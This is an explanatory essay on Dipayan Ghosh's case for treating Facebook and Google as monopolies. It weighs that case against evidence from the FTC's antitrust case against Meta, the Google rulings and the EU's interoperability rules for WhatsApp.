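# Dipayan Ghosh on competition policy for large technology platforms

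## Who is Dipayan Ghosh, and what antitrust debate did they enter?

Dipayan Ghosh is a computer scientist and writer on technology policy who advised the Obama White House and worked on privacy policy at Facebook. From 2018, Ghosh argued in several papers and a book that a handful of internet companies had become monopolies. Ghosh calls their industry the "consumer internet", meaning firms that deal directly with users online and earn money from their data and attention. Facebook, Google and Amazon are the main examples. The argument is part of a wider American dispute over antitrust law, which restrains monopolies and blocks mergers that would weaken competition. Much of that dispute is about whether the law, as US courts have interpreted it since the late 1970s, can deal with services that charge their users no money.

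### Career and main texts

Ghosh's early work was on privacy. According to the University of Connecticut's *Dipayan P. Ghosh*, Ghosh's doctoral thesis at Cornell examined the economic conditions under which companies and consumers would adopt strong privacy standards. Ghosh joined the White House in 2013, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site. The job there concerned what large-scale data collection meant for consumers. The main attempt at a privacy law in that period was the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the administration sent to Congress in 2015. Ghosh recalled in a podcast interview, Brookings' *A New Social Contract for Big Tech* (2020), that nobody in either party would cosponsor it. Ghosh partly blamed a "privacy paradox", in which people benefit from a service like Instagram as soon as they sign up, but any harm from handing over their data comes months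 or years later, so few of them press for protection.

Ghosh worked at Facebook from 2015 to 2017, then became a fellow at New America, a Washington think tank. In 2018, Ghosh joined the Harvard Kennedy School, where Ghosh co-directed the Digital Platforms and Democracy Project. Ghosh has also taught the economics of internet monopolization at Harvard Law School. An undated Tech Policy Press biography, *Dipayan Ghosh*, still lists Ghosh as co-director, now at the Kennedy School's Mossavar-Rahmani Center for Business and Government.

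The main texts date from 2018 to 2020. The dates of the first two come from the Shorenstein Center's *Digital Platforms & Democracy*, a Harvard project page.

- January 2018: *Digital Deceit*, with Ben Scott of New America, traces political disinformation to the technology of online advertising.
- October 2018: Ghosh and Scott, in *Digital Deceit II*, turn that diagnosis into a policy agenda.
- April 2019: Ghosh (2019), in *A New Digital Social Contract to Encourage Internet Competition*, puts the case to competition lawyers in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle.
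- 2019: an article in Harvard Business Review proposes treating Facebook as a utility.
- June 2020: Ghosh (2020), in *Terms of Disservice*, gives the argument at book length and proposes a new "social contract" between the industry and the public.
- August 2020: a paper with the political theorist Josh Simons, Brookings' *Utilities for democracy*, calls for regulating Facebook and Google as public utilities because their ranking algorithms have become part of the infrastructure of public debate.

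Simons was a paid consultant to Facebook when that last paper appeared, working as a visiting researcher on the company's Responsible AI team. The paper discloses this and Ghosh's years at Facebook, and states that the company did not help produce or review it. The paper's conclusions are unfavorable to Facebook, though regulating the company as a utility would leave it intact.

Ghosh wrote less on the subject afterwards. The latest dated text appears to be an article by Srinivasan and Ghosh (2022) in *A new social contract for technology*, published on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, they argue for principles binding both technology companies and states. A short memo from June 2021 specifically on AI policy, listed on the Federation of American Scientists' *Dipayan Ghosh* page, urged the Biden administration to lead on global AI regulation through a "collective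 digital rights agenda". In the 2019 article, artificial intelligence refers to the systems that arrange social feeds and target advertisements.

### From disinformation to competition policy

Ghosh came to antitrust through the 2016 presidential election. Ghosh had consulted on the Clinton campaign and spent the following months researching the Russian operation to influence voters, according to Harvard Magazine's *Dipayan Ghosh on how Russia hacked its way into our politics* (2018). Ghosh was struck that the operation used ordinary tools, which Facebook and Google had built so that companies could sell things.

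*Digital Deceit II* cites advertisements that a congressional committee released. One, placed on Instagram in April 2016 and aimed at people interested in the Tea Party movement or Donald Trump, cost $297, appeared 108,433 times and drew 857 clicks. Another cost $1.10 and appeared 71 times. According to Facebook's own analysis, the Russian operation reached 126 million Americans, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone voted differently. Ghosh and Scott put little weight on the Russian money, which they called a drop in the bucket beside the $1.4 billion that candidates spent online in that election cycle. In the first *Digital Deceit*, according to the summary in APO's *Dipayan Ghosh*, they had denied that the central problem was Russian spies or any particular platform.

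They traced the problem to how the industry makes money. A platform such as Facebook sells advertisers access to users' attention, so it earns more the longer users stay. Its algorithms predict which posts will hold a given user and put those posts first. The user's reactions provide data that improve later predictions and help advertisers target their ads. The calculation never depends on whether a post is true. Propagandists and platforms both seek users' attention, which is why Ghosh wrote in 2019 that their economic incentives are "absolutely aligned".

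If that is right, removing bad posts one at a time leaves the cause in place. In *Their Understanding of Who We Are*, a conversation with Andy Fitch, Ghosh compared moderation to an endless game of "whack-a-mole", in which one automated system promotes whatever engages people and a second is meant to catch the worst of it. Ghosh expected the first to win because it brings in the profit. Ghosh still wanted platforms to take down terrorist videos and hate speech, and praised Twitter for flagging President Trump's posts in 2020, but thought such measures treated only the symptoms.

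The evidence only partly supports this. Ghosh relied on a 2018 study by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, which found that misinformation travelled faster and farther than the truth on Twitter. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to people's own decisions to share. Their study shows that people have an appetite for surprising falsehoods, but it doesn't show that advertising created that appetite or how much ranking algorithms added to it. False rumours have also spread widely on WhatsApp, which for years had neither a ranked feed nor advertisements. The evidence is consistent with a narrower claim, that the business model worsens an existing problem. Ghosh and Scott say roughly this themselves, arguing that the platforms did not cause America's fractured politics but too often make the divisions worse.

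Ghosh's further step, from blaming the business model to blaming monopoly, is more doubtful. Ghosh argued in 2019 that the dominant firms could let these harms continue because their hold on users was secure, so breaking their dominance would serve the public. But a new rival that relied on advertising would have the same reason to promote whatever keeps people scrolling. One case in Ghosh's own article fits the argument poorly. After the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, Facebook closed a service that let advertisers target people with information bought from data brokers. Snap, a much smaller competitor, then announced a very similar service. Ghosh attributed this to the lack of public scrutiny of Snap, which seems fair, but it means that scrutiny pushed Facebook to close the service and competition pushed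 against closing it.

Competition policy is not enough by itself, and Ghosh did not claim it was. *Digital Deceit II* describes all of its measures as necessary and none as sufficient alone.

### Three practices and three reforms

In the 2020 Brookings interview, Ghosh reduced the business model to three practices and proposed a reform for each. The table lists each practice with its reform, and most of the detail in the last column comes from *Digital Deceit II*.

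| Practice | Reform | What the reform would require |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting personal data without limit | Privacy | Rights to see and delete one's data, real consent to its use, and an agency with the power to write rules |
| Using the data in opaque algorithms that rank content and target advertisements | Transparency | Disclosure of who paid for a political advertisement and whom it targeted, and accountability for the social effects of automated decisions |
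| Suppressing rivals | Competition | Stricter merger review, antitrust reform, data portability (a user's right to take their data to another service) and interoperability (the ability of users of one service to communicate with users of another) |

The privacy paradox complicates the privacy reform. Ghosh wanted users to have complete control over what Google collects and infers, and told Brookings that with the responsibility back on them they "shouldn't technically have any complaints". But if people undervalue their data when they sign up for a service, many will presumably click the consent button too. Ghosh's preference for opt-in rules, under which a company may collect nothing until the user agrees, partly addresses this problem. Opt-in rules do little for a person who has no comparable service to switch to, a problem the competition reform could help with.

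A later review of the field for the Social Science Research Council, which cites Ghosh's work, lists examples of the conduct at issue in the debate over whether platforms suppress rivals. Facebook forced its existing users to download its separate Messenger app. Platforms have also copied smaller firms' features, sometimes after inviting those firms to pitch themselves for acquisition, and have tied their own services together in ways that would make them harder to separate later. Copying a competitor's feature, however, is usually lawful and often good for users.

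The political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed letting users choose outside companies, known as middleware providers, to filter their feeds. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Ghosh and Srinivasan (2021) replied that this would leave the platforms' economic power over consumers untouched, and again called for reforms in privacy, transparency and competition.

### The law and the quarrel over its purpose

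Three statutes matter for the competition part. Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits monopolization, but being a monopoly is not itself an offence. The plaintiff must show that a firm holds monopoly power in a defined market and gained or kept it by improper means, not simply by offering a better product. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* describes the forbidden conduct as acts reasonably capable of creating, enlarging or prolonging monopoly power. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, so the government can object before any harm occurs. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, also of 1914, bars "unfair methods of competition", and lawyers still dispute how much that phrase covers.

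The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, used the Sherman Act against Meta, Facebook's parent company, in a case it first filed in December 2020. In a post-trial brief, the FTC (2025) argued that Meta had maintained its monopoly by acquiring Instagram and WhatsApp. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* (2025) reported that the judge ruled for Meta in November 2025 and remarked that the agency had struggled to define the market's boundaries.

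These statutes contain little about what competition is for. Since the late 1970s the prevailing answer has been the consumer welfare standard, under which conduct is unlawful when it harms consumers, chiefly through price, output or quality. Robert Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) did much to establish it. Ghosh objected that American courts had come to equate consumer welfare mainly with monetary prices. Facebook charges its users no money, so a court that looks for a price rise will find none, however much data the company takes. The standard can cover this harm, since weaker privacy can count as lower quality, but the harm is hard to measure. Ghosh partly concedes this in the 2019 article, which calls existing enforcement ill-equipped unless somebody puts a value on the data.

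Defenders of the standard point to large firms that innovate and sell wanted products at very low prices, as *Antitrust in the Age of AI* (2024) reports. Ghosh's article also cites the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp for the view that the standard gives regulators clear guidance on how courts will read the law, and gives businesses some certainty about what the law allows. It cites Phil Verveer, then Ghosh's colleague at Harvard, for the warning that monopoly cases take many years and enormous resources. The Meta case supports that warning, since it took almost five years to reach a ruling.

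The main challenge comes from the new Brandeis school, named after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who regarded concentrated private power as a danger to democracy. Its members, including the legal scholars Lina Khan and Tim Wu, want antitrust law to limit such power as well as high prices. *Self-Regulating Platforms and Antitrust Justice*, a law review article with a similar outlook, complains that American law treats the freedom of private conglomerates as supreme and marginalizes people's needs as citizens and workers. The school gained influence when President Biden made Khan chair of the FTC in 2021. Opponents call the movement populist, and ITIF (2025), a think tank that predicted the FTC would lose its case against Facebook, pointed out that both parties had taken the movement up: the first Trump administration sued the company, the Biden administration refiled the case,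 and the second Trump administration took it to trial.

Ghosh shared the school's complaint about price and its concern for democracy, and in 2019 called for changes that its members could have endorsed. Ghosh wanted the FTC to reconsider a 2015 policy statement that had limited its use of Section 5, or else Congress to legislate, so that regulators could act against internet monopolies by restricting harmful practices, breaking companies up or requiring them to deal with competitors. In November 2022, the FTC announced a return to rigorous enforcement of Section 5. Ghosh came to disagree with the school about the remedy, preferring utility regulation to break-ups.

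The old statutes have since fared better in court than Ghosh's criticism suggested. Two federal judges have found Google an illegal monopolist, one in online search and the other in advertising technology, although neither broke the company up (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*). Courts could reach those findings because the government proved conduct as well as size, and Ghosh's account of the companies' conduct had shifted. The 2019 article also lists three pillars of the business model, but instead of the suppression of rivals it includes the building of "tremendously compelling platforms" that gain from network effects, meaning that each becomes more useful to its users as more people join. Section 2 allows a firm to build such platforms. A court can act on the charge that Ghosh added in 2020, of keeping rivals out by anti-competitive means,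 but that charge needs separate proof.

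## How do data and algorithms make a platform dominant, and does the evidence agree?

Ghosh starts with what users give Facebook and Google in place of money, rather than with market definition and market share, where courts usually start in a monopolization case. He argues that the companies use what they collect for prediction and advertising, and that this gives them a position rivals cannot challenge. The evidence supports the early steps of this argument fairly well but the conclusion less so, mainly because of TikTok.

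### Paying with attention and data

Ghosh told Fitch that the currency of the consumer internet is people's attention and personal data. A platform collects both, sorts its users into groups and sells advertisers the chance to reach a group. In the 2019 article, Ghosh called the advertising money a "mere byproduct" of the attention and data that users provide. On that view, Amazon's share of digital advertising, which grew from 6.8% to 8.8% in a year, did not threaten Google and Facebook, which together had nearly 60%. Competition for users' attention was what mattered, and Ghosh thought each company's position in it was "absolutely secure".

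Users rarely notice this price, since few of them know what their data is worth. Ghosh therefore described their "privacy prices" as "perfectly inelastic", meaning that people don't use a service any less when it takes more of their data. Taken literally, that is surely too strong, and Ghosh gave no figures to support it.

Data also differs from money in that one platform can collect it without leaving less for its rivals. A person can give the same location and shopping habits to both Instagram and TikTok, though they can't spend the same hour on both. Data therefore protects a platform only if the platform can collect information that its rivals can't.

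Ghosh's main example is the Facebook pixel, a piece of code that other organizations put on their websites. When someone opens a New York Times article, the page sends a request to Facebook, which returns a tiny invisible object containing the code. Ghosh told Fitch that Facebook then learns how the reader reached the article, when and where they read it, how long they stayed and what they did on the page. In return, the newspaper can advertise to people who have visited its site, or to others who resemble them.

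Ghosh said that publishers get traffic from Facebook only if they agree to this exchange. That seems overstated, since anybody can post a link to an article whether or not the page carries a pixel. But the pixel does let Facebook track people across sites it doesn't own, and a publisher has little reason to install one for a platform with few users. Some of the same information is also for sale. Before Facebook closed its data-broker service in 2018, Audi could use data collected by Oracle to target ads at people who had recently walked into a BMW or Mercedes dealership. Snap launched a similar service, which suggests that this kind of data was not much of a barrier to competitors.

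### From prediction to revenue

In the Brookings paper, Simons and Ghosh describe a simple model called p(click), which estimates how likely a given user is to click on a given advertisement. It learns from records of which kinds of people clicked on which kinds of advertisements. Real systems combine hundreds of predictions, such as whether the person will share the advertisement or buy the product, and use them to run an auction. Simons and Ghosh use the model to explain bias. If women have tended to click on advertisements for lower-paid jobs than men have, the model will keep showing them those advertisements. The model also shows why accurate predictions are worth money.

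Take an illustrative case in which advertisers pay $1 for each click:

revenue per 1,000 views = 1,000 × click rate × price per click

A platform that shows 1,000 advertisements and earns $1 per click makes $10 at a click rate of 1.0%. If better data lets it match advertisements to people more closely and the rate rises to 1.2%, it earns $12, or 20% more, from the same number of views. If better ranking of posts also keeps people scrolling until they have seen 1,100 advertisements, it earns $13.20. The platform can spend the extra money on improving its service, which attracts more use and so more data. Simons and Ghosh describe much the same loop, in which data about one person becomes valuable when a company can combine it with data about millions of others.

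Evidence from the FTC's case against Meta supports the link between relevance and revenue. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia cited testimony that the "vast majority" of Meta's projected revenue growth came from making advertisements more relevant. The rate at which users bought something because of Meta's advertisements had also risen steadily. Neither fact shows how much of the improvement came from more data and how much from better algorithms.

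More data also brings diminishing returns. If the true click rate of a new advertisement is 1%, a platform's estimate after 100 views will typically be wrong by about 1 percentage point, which makes it useless. After 10,000 views the typical error is 0.1 points, and after a million it is 0.01. Each tenfold gain in accuracy takes a hundred times as much data, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of views, and the later gains are worth much less. A large platform can postpone this limit by using its extra data to distinguish ever narrower groups of people, but the advantage that remains has to be measured. The Brookings paper took no firm position on whether Facebook and Google are natural monopolies, and asked antitrust enforcers to find out what kinds of network effects the companies' algorithms produce.

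The ordinary network effect, which keeps people on a service because their friends use it, is separate from the data loop, which makes the service better at guessing what people want. Ghosh told Fitch that a platform's value rises "exponentially" as users join. Counting the possible pairs of users gives a more modest estimate. 100 people make 4,950 pairs and 200 people make 19,900, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the possible connections. Even that estimate is too high, since most people want to hear from only a few of the others.

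### Facebook's share of the market

Ghosh told Fitch that Facebook had more than 90% of the social media market. The figure depends on sorting services by purpose, with Facebook for keeping up with people, Instagram for sharing images and YouTube for sharing video. Ghosh conceded that if the market also included Snapchat, Twitter, YouTube, TikTok and other applications, Facebook might not reach 50%.

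Some invented figures show how this happens. Suppose that people spend 90 units of time on Facebook and 10 on very similar services. Facebook has 90% of that market and looks like a monopolist. If the market also includes the 110 units that the same people spend on YouTube, TikTok and the rest, Facebook has 90 of 210 units, or 43%, even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

Ghosh didn't say whether the 90% referred to users, hours or revenue. Sorting services by function also makes dominance a little too easy to find, because almost any successful service will dominate a market defined as what it does best. But Germany's competition authority also defined the market narrowly, and the 2019 article reports that it put Facebook's share of social media there at 80%.

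A second figure is weaker. According to the Brookings paper, "by one measure" over 70% of all internet traffic goes through sites that Facebook and Google own. An endnote traces this to a blogger's 2017 analysis of data from Parse.ly, a company that tracks visits to its clients' websites. The endnote also notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren had caused controversy by using the same statistic, and it cites a rebuttal. Such data can show how readers reach publishers' pages, and the paper uses Parse.ly's figures for that elsewhere. But someone who finds a newspaper article through Google still ends up on the newspaper's site. The figure may be some evidence of publishers' dependence on the two companies, but very little evidence about all internet traffic.

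### What the Meta trial found

The FTC sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, which the agency had allowed at the time, and a judge had to decide how to define Meta's market. The FTC called the market "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe.

Boasberg ruled that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market as Facebook and Instagram. Meta's apps had changed since the purchases. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. Most of what replaced it was short videos from strangers, chosen by an algorithm.

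The legal test is whether a single owner of Facebook and Instagram would profit by making them slightly worse, perhaps by 5%. If too many people would move to TikTok for that to be profitable, TikTok is in the market. Nobody had measured that directly, so Boasberg looked at where people went when the apps became costly or unavailable.

The judge gave most weight to an experiment by the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta. List tracked the phones of 6,000 people for four weeks, then paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. The paid group cut its use by about two-thirds. List then divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of people's time. A ratio above 1 means people picked the app as a replacement and weren't just carrying on with their usual habits.

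| App people turned to | Ratio when paid to use Facebook less | Ratio when paid to use Instagram less |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instagram | 4.0 | — |
| Facebook | — | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

These results count against the FTC's market definition, since TikTok and YouTube did better than Snapchat in both groups. They don't entirely favor Meta either, because by this measure the closest substitute for Facebook was Instagram, which Meta had bought.

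Bans and outages gave similar results. India banned TikTok in 2020, and nine months later Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook, while time spent stayed flat in a comparison group built from similar countries. Time on Instagram rose by 150%, against about 25% in the comparison group. When TikTok went offline in the United States for half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58% or 72% more than on previous weekends, and Facebook 10% or 12% more, depending on the data.

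None of this evidence quite matches the legal test, because losing an app, or earning $4 an hour for avoiding it, gives users a much stronger reason to switch than a 5% drop in quality would. Boasberg admitted this, but he thought the evidence all supported the same conclusion, and the FTC had offered no substitution data of its own.

The FTC had a serious objection, which antitrust lawyers call the Cellophane fallacy. A monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave, so at that price even poor substitutes look close. Boasberg replied that advertising, the FTC's main measure of the price to users, has little effect on how much they use the apps. People shown no advertisements on Facebook spent only 7% more time there, whereas Meta estimated that people who had downloaded TikTok used Facebook 17% to 26% less. This seems a good answer to the FTC but a weaker one to Ghosh, who thought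 that part of the price was data people don't notice giving. Users' reactions can't reveal an overcharge they don't notice. But if they don't notice it, rivals have little reason to compete by taking less data, so it is unclear how a more competitive market would help.

After defining the market, Boasberg calculated Meta's share of it. He preferred to measure share by time spent, because many people use all of these free apps and a count of users would include the same person several times. But time spent favours video apps, so he also looked at user numbers.

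| Apps in the market | Measure | Meta's share |
|---|---|---:|
| Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, MeWe, TikTok and YouTube | Time spent | About 30% |
| The same without YouTube | Time spent | 54% |
| The same without YouTube | Monthly users | 59% |
| The same without YouTube | Daily users | 62% |

The figures without YouTube came from the FTC's expert, Scott Hemphill. Boasberg doubted his neutrality because Hemphill had urged the government to investigate Meta before the FTC hired him. Even those figures were too low, since the Supreme Court has never found monopoly power at a share below 75%, and lower courts have generally required at least 65% or 70%. The point Ghosh had conceded about market definition proved decisive.

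### Harm when the price is zero

Ghosh expected monopoly to hurt users in ways that prices wouldn't show. The harms he described in the conversation with Fitch included poisonous discussion, invasions of privacy and a "monopoly rent" that the company collects in attention and data. The 2019 article adds a loss of innovation, with journalism as the main example. Ghosh wrote that platforms had once sent readers to news sites but then began opening articles inside their own apps and keeping the revenue from those clicks.

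If a free product gets worse, antitrust lawyers treat the decline as a rise in its "quality-adjusted price". Judge Boasberg accepted this principle but rejected the FTC's evidence that Meta's quality had declined. The FTC pointed out that Meta had increased its advertising, and the share of posts on Facebook's mobile feed that were advertisements tripled between 2014 and 2022. But the advertisements had become more relevant and the apps had gained features, so Boasberg was not persuaded that the product as a whole had got worse. Surveys also showed that users' opinion of Meta had fallen, with the biggest fall after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but he concluded that the surveys mostly reflected news coverage.

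The FTC also argued that Meta had neglected posts from friends, which users said they wanted to see more of. Facebook had tested this by showing some people 20% more of these posts and others 20% fewer, and the time people spent hardly changed. But Instagram users who had Reels, Meta's short videos from strangers, spent almost 50% more time on the app than a group who didn't have them because Meta had withheld them. Boasberg saw this as Meta giving its customers what they wanted.

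Under Ghosh's theory, the same result means almost the opposite. If users pay with their attention, then people with Reels are paying almost 50% more. They may be getting a better product in return, or they may be scrolling longer than they would like, which is closer to Ghosh's picture of companies that "addict" their users. Distinguishing between the two would require evidence other than time spent, such as whether people would choose to limit their use if they could do so easily.

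None of the FTC's three arguments about quality concerned data collection, so the trial did not really test the harm Ghosh cared about most. Boasberg also left open the possibility that Meta's apps had improved but were still worse than they would have been with more competition. He conceded that direct proof of this is hard to find, but the FTC had to prove the monopoly first. Anyone making Ghosh's case in court therefore has to prove market power without using prices as evidence before the judge will give much weight to harms that also have no price.

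### The appeal

The FTC appealed in January 2026. An FTC spokesperson said that Meta's market power had been plainly visible in 2020, according to Bloomberg's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). But Boasberg had required proof of a monopoly at the time of trial. The statute the FTC used allows an injunction only where a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law.

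In May the FTC argued that the judge should have assessed the market as it stood when the agency sued, and more than two dozen state attorneys general then backed the appeal, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. This argument is probably the FTC's most promising, because Boasberg wrote that its narrow market might have existed in 2020. In its August reply, Meta stressed that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Those numbers help Meta much less if the court should have used the earlier date.

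The FTC was still asking the appeals court to revive the case in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Even if the agency won on the date, it would still have to show that buying Instagram and WhatsApp was anticompetitive, a question Boasberg never reached.

### Does more data keep rivals out?

In 2020, Ghosh considered whether new apps might take some of Facebook's share and told Fitch, "I would argue that they won't." TikTok had 93 million monthly users in the United States that September and more than 170 million by early 2025. Young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok spread among them. The prediction was wrong by the measure Ghosh thought mattered, users' attention. It can hold only if the market is defined as keeping up with friends, which is now a small part of what people do on Meta's apps.

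TikTok succeeded by avoiding the network effect. Videos in its main feed are selected based on each person's predicted interests, so new users don't need friends on the app. Facebook had been collecting data for 14 years when TikTok reached the United States in 2018, but that didn't stop TikTok from succeeding. Some of Facebook's older data had also lost value. Boasberg described longtime users' friend lists as an often outdated record of people they once knew, whose posts had become less interesting to them.

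TikTok's success shows that a large stock of data is not enough to keep a well-funded rival out of social media, but it doesn't refute the data loop. TikTok belonged to ByteDance, an established Chinese company, so we can infer little from its rise about a small start-up's chances. The loop may also be stronger in search, because people type many rare queries that a small rival seldom sees. A court has found that Google monopolized that market.

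Meta's response to TikTok suggests that other advantages mattered too. Meta copied TikTok's format as Reels, which meant training and running a large AI model and rebuilding much of its apps. Reels cost about $4 billion in 2024, and Meta expected to spend $4.5 billion in 2025. Meta could also show Reels to people who already used its apps, including 240 million active Facebook users in America. Few companies have that much money, computing power and audience. Although Meta lost some of its users' attention, its advertising revenue still reached $161 billion in 2024. The companies did compete for people's attention, but that competition did little about the harms that worried Ghosh.

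The feedback loop describes generative AI less well than it describes feeds. A click model learns from the behaviour of a platform's own users, but a language model learns mostly from text its developer gathered elsewhere, so a new company can start without any customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both did, though they depended on much larger companies for computing power. Records of users' conversations might eventually give the leading firms a lasting advantage, but evidence about clicks on advertisements can't show whether they will.

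## Which competition remedies did Ghosh propose, and how have they worked where tried?

Ghosh wanted tighter control of mergers, changes to antitrust law, and a right for users to take their data elsewhere. Governments have since tried versions of several of these ideas, mostly in Europe, with modest results so far. The largest American experiment is a court order that makes Google share search data with its rivals.

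### The proposals, 2018 to 2020

In *Digital Deceit II*, Ghosh and Scott first proposed that regulators restrict large platforms' purchases of competitors that were gaining momentum. The platforms had made such purchases openly, including Instagram for $1 billion and WhatsApp for $19 billion. If regulators approved a deal, Ghosh and Scott wanted them to limit data sharing between the merged services.

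Ghosh and Scott also wanted merger review to consider data. Facebook and Instagram arguably served different markets, but both collected data for targeting advertisements, which brought in most of the revenue. A regulator would probably have to put a price on personal data to judge such a deal. They thought this was feasible because companies and investors already do it when they value an acquisition. They suggested practicing on old mergers that had received little scrutiny.

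In antitrust law, they saw promise in predatory pricing cases, which target companies that sell below cost to drive out rivals. This looks like one of their weaker ideas. A search engine is free to its users, but advertisers more than cover its costs, so a court that counts both sides of the business will find a profit.

They listed five other measures that officials could impose on a dominant or merging firm:

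- keeping the privacy promises it had already made
- disclosing how it moves data between its services
- giving officials access to its records and staff
- paying into a public trust fund for journalism
- following rules like those for public utilities, if evidence showed that it was a monopoly or part of a tight oligopoly

The record on privacy promises is discouraging. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, the FTC warned the companies to honor WhatsApp's commitments to its users. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook. The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for saying during the merger review that it couldn't reliably match accounts on the two services. The fine was less than 1% of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp, and the merger stood.

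Canada has tried something close to the journalism fund. A 2023 law requires large platforms to pay for news, and Google agreed to contribute C$100 million a year. Meta stopped showing news in Canada rather than pay. The fund that Ghosh and Scott proposed might avoid this problem, since a company would still owe the levy if it dropped news. But by 2019 Ghosh sounded less keen on such payments, saying that a social media tax to support journalism would make the internet less open.

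The proposals changed in other ways over the next two years.

| Subject | 2018, with Scott | 2019 | 2020, with Simons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | Restrict purchases of competitors and consider data in merger review | Equip regulators to analyze data sharing between merged firms | Presume that acquisitions by dominant platforms harm competition |
| Antitrust law | Predatory pricing cases, the five measures above | Wider powers, including break-ups and a duty to deal with competitors | Lower the burden of proof, alongside utility regulation |
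| Users' data | Portability and interoperability | Portability to other internet firms, banks or healthcare providers | Not among the four duties proposed for Facebook and Google |

Ghosh also wavered on who owns the data. The 2018 report says portability is about control and "not about data ownership", but the 2019 article says people are "perhaps" right to call personal information the customer's property. This matters because owners can usually sell what they own, including to the companies Ghosh wanted to restrain.

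### Portability and interoperability

Suppose Maria wants to leave Facebook for a new social network. Data portability lets her take ten years of photos with her, but her friends are still on Facebook, so they won't see the photos on the new network. Interoperability would let her write to those friends, and perhaps comment on their posts, without a Facebook account. This would give the new network a share of the network effect that had kept her on Facebook.

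Since 2020, Facebook has let users copy their photos to Google Photos. The feature uses technology from the Data Transfer Project, which Google, Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft set up to move data between their services. Ghosh and Scott welcomed the project in 2018, but complained that its designers saw moving data as something people do only when they switch providers.

Their own plan was far more ambitious. Any large company that trades in personal data would have to release a person's data on request, in a standard format, including what the company had inferred about them. Users would keep the data in a "data wallet". Since few people want to negotiate with dozens of companies, regulated data management services would do it for them, much as a robo-adviser manages investments. A user would state preferences, and the service would use them to accept or reject each company's terms. The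 government might enroll everyone in a basic public version, and private firms could build on it to help people switch services, pool their data or sell it.

Ghosh and Scott called this a provocation and left many details open. They conceded that some of the value of a person's data comes from combining it with other people's, which seems a serious difficulty. A new company could learn what Maria likes from her wallet alone, but it would need a great many wallets to train a good ranking system.

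The EU's Digital Markets Act is the closest test of these ideas. It applies to very large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". These platforms must let users transfer their data for free, with continuous, real-time access. They also need a user's consent before combining personal data from separate services, which resembles the merger condition Ghosh and Scott wanted.

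Among social and communication services, the Act requires interoperability only for messaging, so Facebook doesn't have to show Maria her friends' posts on another network. WhatsApp must connect, free of charge, to rival apps whose developers request it. This requirement applies first to messages between two people, then to group chats two years after designation and to calls after four years. According to Stan (2026), in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*, the other app must serve EU users, encrypt messages end to end and complete Meta's onboarding process.

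The obligations took effect in March 2024. Meta opened one-to-one chats to two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, in 2025 and announced group chats in December 2026. Only BirdyChat, now called Balsio, supports group chats so far. Stan gives no figures for how many people use these features, but two partners in almost three years, neither of them a major rival, is a poor result.

One obstacle is that WhatsApp users have to turn the feature on. Suppose half of them did, and a Balsio user wanted to form a group with five friends on WhatsApp. If the friends chose independently, the chance that all five could join would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Friends can ask each other to change a setting, but installing WhatsApp is easier than persuading five people. Signal and Threema, two messaging apps known for privacy, were among the likelier partners but have also stayed away. They said in 2024 that connecting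 to WhatsApp would weaken their users' protection.

The Commission has acted faster for AI companies. On 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to give rival chatbots free access to WhatsApp within five working days, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). Meta called this "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. The order was an interim measure, the first since 2019, in an antitrust investigation and didn't rely on the Digital Markets Act. The chatbot companies were already asking for access, which may be why ordering Meta to open WhatsApp looks more useful for them than it has for messaging apps.

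### Can privacy and competition work against each other?

Data about one person is often also about other people. Facebook used to let outside apps collect information about a user's friends, and Cambridge Analytica benefited from this openness. Around 270,000 people installed a personality quiz, and through them its developer obtained data on as many as 87 million. A broad right to portability could cause the same problem if Maria's wallet included her friends' messages and photos.

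Ghosh and Scott acknowledged that wallets full of personal data raise "serious questions about vulnerability", but argued that data can be secure without Silicon Valley holding it. That may address the risk of hacking, but it doesn't protect a user's friends who never agreed to have their data transferred.

*Disciplining Mechanisms* (Ormerod 2026) quotes the legal scholar Julie Cohen's warning that antitrust measures that extend data flows will worsen privacy unless separate privacy measures accompany them. As written, Ghosh's plan meets that condition. The 2019 article calls for competition policy "in tandem with comprehensive privacy reforms", and the 2018 report has a full chapter on privacy.

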